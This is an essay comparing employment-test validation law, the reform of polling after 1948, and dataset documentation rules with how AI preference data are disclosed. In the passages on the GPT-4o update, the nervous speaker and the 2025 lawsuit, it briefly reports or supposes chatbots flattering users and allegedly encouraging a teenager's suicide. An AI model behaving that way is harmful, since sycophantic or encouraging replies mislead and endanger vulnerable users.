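A 1971 Supreme Court case gave American employers a stronger reason to validate their tests (FindLaw reproduces the opinion). The case concerned the Duke Power Company, which until 1965 employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the Labor Department. The highest-paid jobs there paid less than the lowest-paid jobs in the all-white operating departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect and banned discrimination at work, the company began to require two aptitude tests and a high school diploma for new employees in every department except Labor.

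Existing workers without a diploma could soon transfer by passing a general intelligence test and a test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. In a separate case, federal officials found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two.

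Thirteen of the plant's 14 Black employees sued. The company had never properly studied whether the tests predicted performance, and a vice president testified only that the company expected them to improve the workforce generally. White employees without diplomas, hired before the company required them, were still doing the same jobs satisfactorily.

The Court ruled unanimously for the workers. It held that an employer, even one with good intentions, may not use a test that disproportionately excludes a racial group unless it can show that the test is related to the job. A test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". The intelligence test may well have measured intelligence, but the company had no evidence that the score was relevant to the work. Similarly, a developer who chooses a medical chatbot by its score for general appeal lacks evidence that the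 score is relevant to medical use.

### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII. Its Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC (1978) adopted jointly with other federal agencies, include a rule of thumb for deciding when a difference between groups is large enough to matter. EEOC's *Questions & Answers* gives this example:

1. An employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants, or 60%, and 12 of 40 Black applicants, or 30%.
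2. The lower rate divided by the higher is 30/60, or 50%.
3. This is below four-fifths (80%), so officials will usually presume that the process has an *adverse impact*.
4. The employer then has to produce evidence that the procedures responsible are valid.

The rule can mislead in both directions. If an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the ratio is 67%, but hiring one more woman in place of a man would reverse the gap. Now suppose a ban on people with arrest records excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The ratio of those who pass is 90/96, or 94%, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact if the numbers were large enough to rule out chance.

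The guidelines also state that evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking everyone who passes. Reward-model benchmarks have the same limitation.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has rejected much of this approach. In April 2025 the president issued an executive order for federal agencies to stop, wherever possible, relying on differences in outcomes as grounds for liability. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. In the department's view, an employer need only show that a test is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose.

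Former officials object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC.

National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* adds that the agency has sent the rescission to the White House for review. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed the guidelines from its own regulations but still requires federal agencies to use job-related selection methods.

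Congress wrote the basic rule into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue over a test that excludes their group without good reason. Employers would lose the official instructions for proving that a test is valid, and courts would have to decide how much weight to give the old ones. The rule also covers AI hiring tools. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the rule is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for these tools.

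### The inquiry into the 1948 polls

Pollsters accepted outside scrutiny after wrongly predicting Truman's defeat. Within days of the election, the Social Science Research Council, an independent research body, appointed a committee under the statistician Samuel Wilks. Gallup, Roper and Crossley opened their files to the committee, which reported before the end of the year. It blamed poor sampling and interviewing, and the pollsters' failure to allow for undecided voters and late changes of mind, though it could not determine exactly how much each had contributed. It also criticised the pollsters for presenting their forecasts too confidently.

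Pollsters and academics founded the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) in 1947, and it adopted a code of ethics in 1960 and disclosure standards later that decade. Under its current code, researchers who publish a poll must say who paid for it, whom it was meant to represent, how they found the respondents, what exactly they asked and how they weighted the answers. The association can do little more than criticise an offender publicly, as it did in 2009 when the firm Strategic Vision refused to explain its methods.

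Disclosure doesn't make polls accurate. In 2020 American polls had their largest errors in 40 years, and an AAPOR committee ruled out several causes but could not establish the real one. Still, the committee had outside experts and data from many firms. The nearest equivalent for preference data is OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, in which the company investigated itself and chose what to publish.

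### Datasheets, checklists and the EU AI Act

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those supplied with electronic components. The datasheet would record why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and what it is suitable for. Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS later introduced checklists for authors. The European Union's AI Act goes further by imposing legal duties.

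| Safeguard | What it asks about human judgements | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Who collected the data, their pay, and any checks on the data | Nobody, unless a publisher or employer insists |
| NeurIPS checklist | The full instructions, screenshots and pay | Authors of conference papers, who may answer "no" and explain why |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Labelling methods, and assumptions about what the data measure | Providers of listed systems, such as hiring tools |
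| AI Act, public summary | The main sources and types of training data | Providers of general-purpose models |
| AI Act, technical documentation | How the provider obtained, selected and filtered the data | Providers of general-purpose models, for regulators who request it |

Of the EU AI Act's duties, those for high-risk systems come closest to the testing Standards. Article 10 requires data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Providers must also state what their data are supposed to measure, which is the first step towards construct validity. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed that May to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

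Their scope is narrow. A company that trains an AI system to score job applicants' presentations will have to follow Article 10, but a company whose general chatbot reassures a nervous speaker will not. The chatbot's developer must instead publish a summary of the model's training data. This requirement took effect in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 for models released before then. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The summary covers data from every stage of training, including preference data, but the official template does not require developers to describe annotators' instructions or backgrounds.

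Legal wording also leaves much to interpretation. For example, the Act leaves the provider to work out which target population "sufficiently representative" refers to. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, surveyed more than 180 people in the EU who work with data and found large gaps between respondents' practice and regulatory expectations. Respondents wanted better tools and closer work with lawyers.

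### Three documents compared

Two recent datasets and a model card (a short document describing a finished model) show how much disclosure varies. PRISM comes closest to a pollster's standard because it documents who took part and what each person preferred. The project also had approval from a university ethics committee and consent from participants, as a study by survey researchers would.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference includes individual annotators' scores and the reasons for them. NVIDIA hired the annotators through outside vendors, mainly for their skills and languages. That is sensible for a dataset meant to improve a model's work in many fields, but readers can learn little from it about whose tastes the dataset represents.

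Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists human-preference data among the training material, but omits how many people supplied the data, what instructions they followed and how often they agreed. A poll published with so little detail would fail AAPOR's rules. A model card has a different purpose, and Google may give regulators more detail in private, but readers outside the company can't assess the preference data.

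The most commercially important of the three documents therefore discloses the least. Three cases are few, but they fit the incentives. Academic researchers gain credit when others reuse their data, and NVIDIA sells chips to people who train models, while a company selling a chatbot helps its competitors by publishing its data.

### Why uptake is uneven

Validity studies are probably lacking because interviewing annotators, repeating items and following up with users all take time, and nothing requires developers to do this work. Eckman and colleagues add that few AI researchers have any training in data collection. But time can't explain why companies keep their annotation instructions private, since the documents already exist. Eckman and colleagues ask AI researchers to release their instructions, along with screenshots and an account of how they chose annotators.

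Secrecy is a better explanation for that. Instructions reveal what a company wants its model to do well, and publishing rules about dangerous requests might help people get round them. These concerns are legitimate, but they don't justify withholding everything. Test publishers keep future questions secret but still publish evidence about reliability and validity. Since 2015, Google has published its long guidelines for people who rate search results, despite commercial reasons not to.

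The law also gives few people grounds to complain about preference data. The workers at Dan River knew which test had blocked their promotion, and Title VII let them challenge it without proving that the company meant to discriminate. A reward model, by contrast, scores replies rather than people. If a chatbot flatters the nervous speaker into giving a bad presentation, the speaker can't trace the advice to particular labels and would struggle to prove in court that the labels caused the harm.

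Lawsuits could change this. In 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. Such cases concern the product, not the dataset, but a court can order a company to hand over documents about how it trained the model.

Annotators are in a weak position to demand better methods. Eckman and colleagues note that research rules generally treat them as people performing a task, not as subjects of a study, and that many earn less than the minimum wage. Many are independent contractors, whom Title VII generally does not protect. A screening test for annotators, such as the one OpenAI used in 2022, is much like an employment test, but a company that gives one to contractors usually does not have to show that it is valid.

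Treating annotators as workers makes sense when they apply a company's policy, but less sense when a developer wants their own opinions, because they are then acting as survey respondents. In Coyne's terms, annotators who serve as evidence of public opinion have a better claim to be research subjects than those who serve as an extension of the designers. Ethics committees would still not solve the measurement problem, since their main job is to protect participants.

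### The case against formal standards

Psychological testing and polling both managed for decades without formal rules. The army tested 1.7 million men more than 35 years before psychologists published their first recommendations, and Gallup had been polling for about three decades before AAPOR set disclosure standards. Researchers first applied RLHF to language models in 2019, so preference datasets are not late in getting such rules by comparison. Rules written in 2022 might also have required practices that developers have since improved or abandoned.

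Delay did harm, though, because Brigham's conclusions about immigrants circulated for seven years before he retracted them. AI developers also have less excuse for waiting, because they can borrow methods that psychologists had to invent.

A more serious objection is that standards can protect bad instruments. During the Senate debate on Title VII, Senator Clifford Case opposed a draft amendment that would have allowed employers to use any professionally designed test, good or bad. Congress passed a narrower version, but Duke Power still argued that it permitted the company's tests. The four-fifths rule has a similar weakness. An employer who hired by tossing a coin would tend to select every group at the same rate, and the guidelines would then require no evidence that coin tosses predict performance.

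A developer could likewise complete every field of a datasheet for a dataset in which annotators had just chosen the longer reply. If buyers treated the datasheet as a certificate of quality, it might do more harm than having no datasheet. This is a strong argument against rules that approve a dataset once its developer has filled in the forms, but a weaker one against disclosure. Morton and Brigham both published enough of their data for later researchers to check their work, and neither had to satisfy a standard first. A rule requiring developers to publish their instructions, recruitment methods and annotators' individual answers would let critics check preference data in the same way, even before anyone agrees on the best method.
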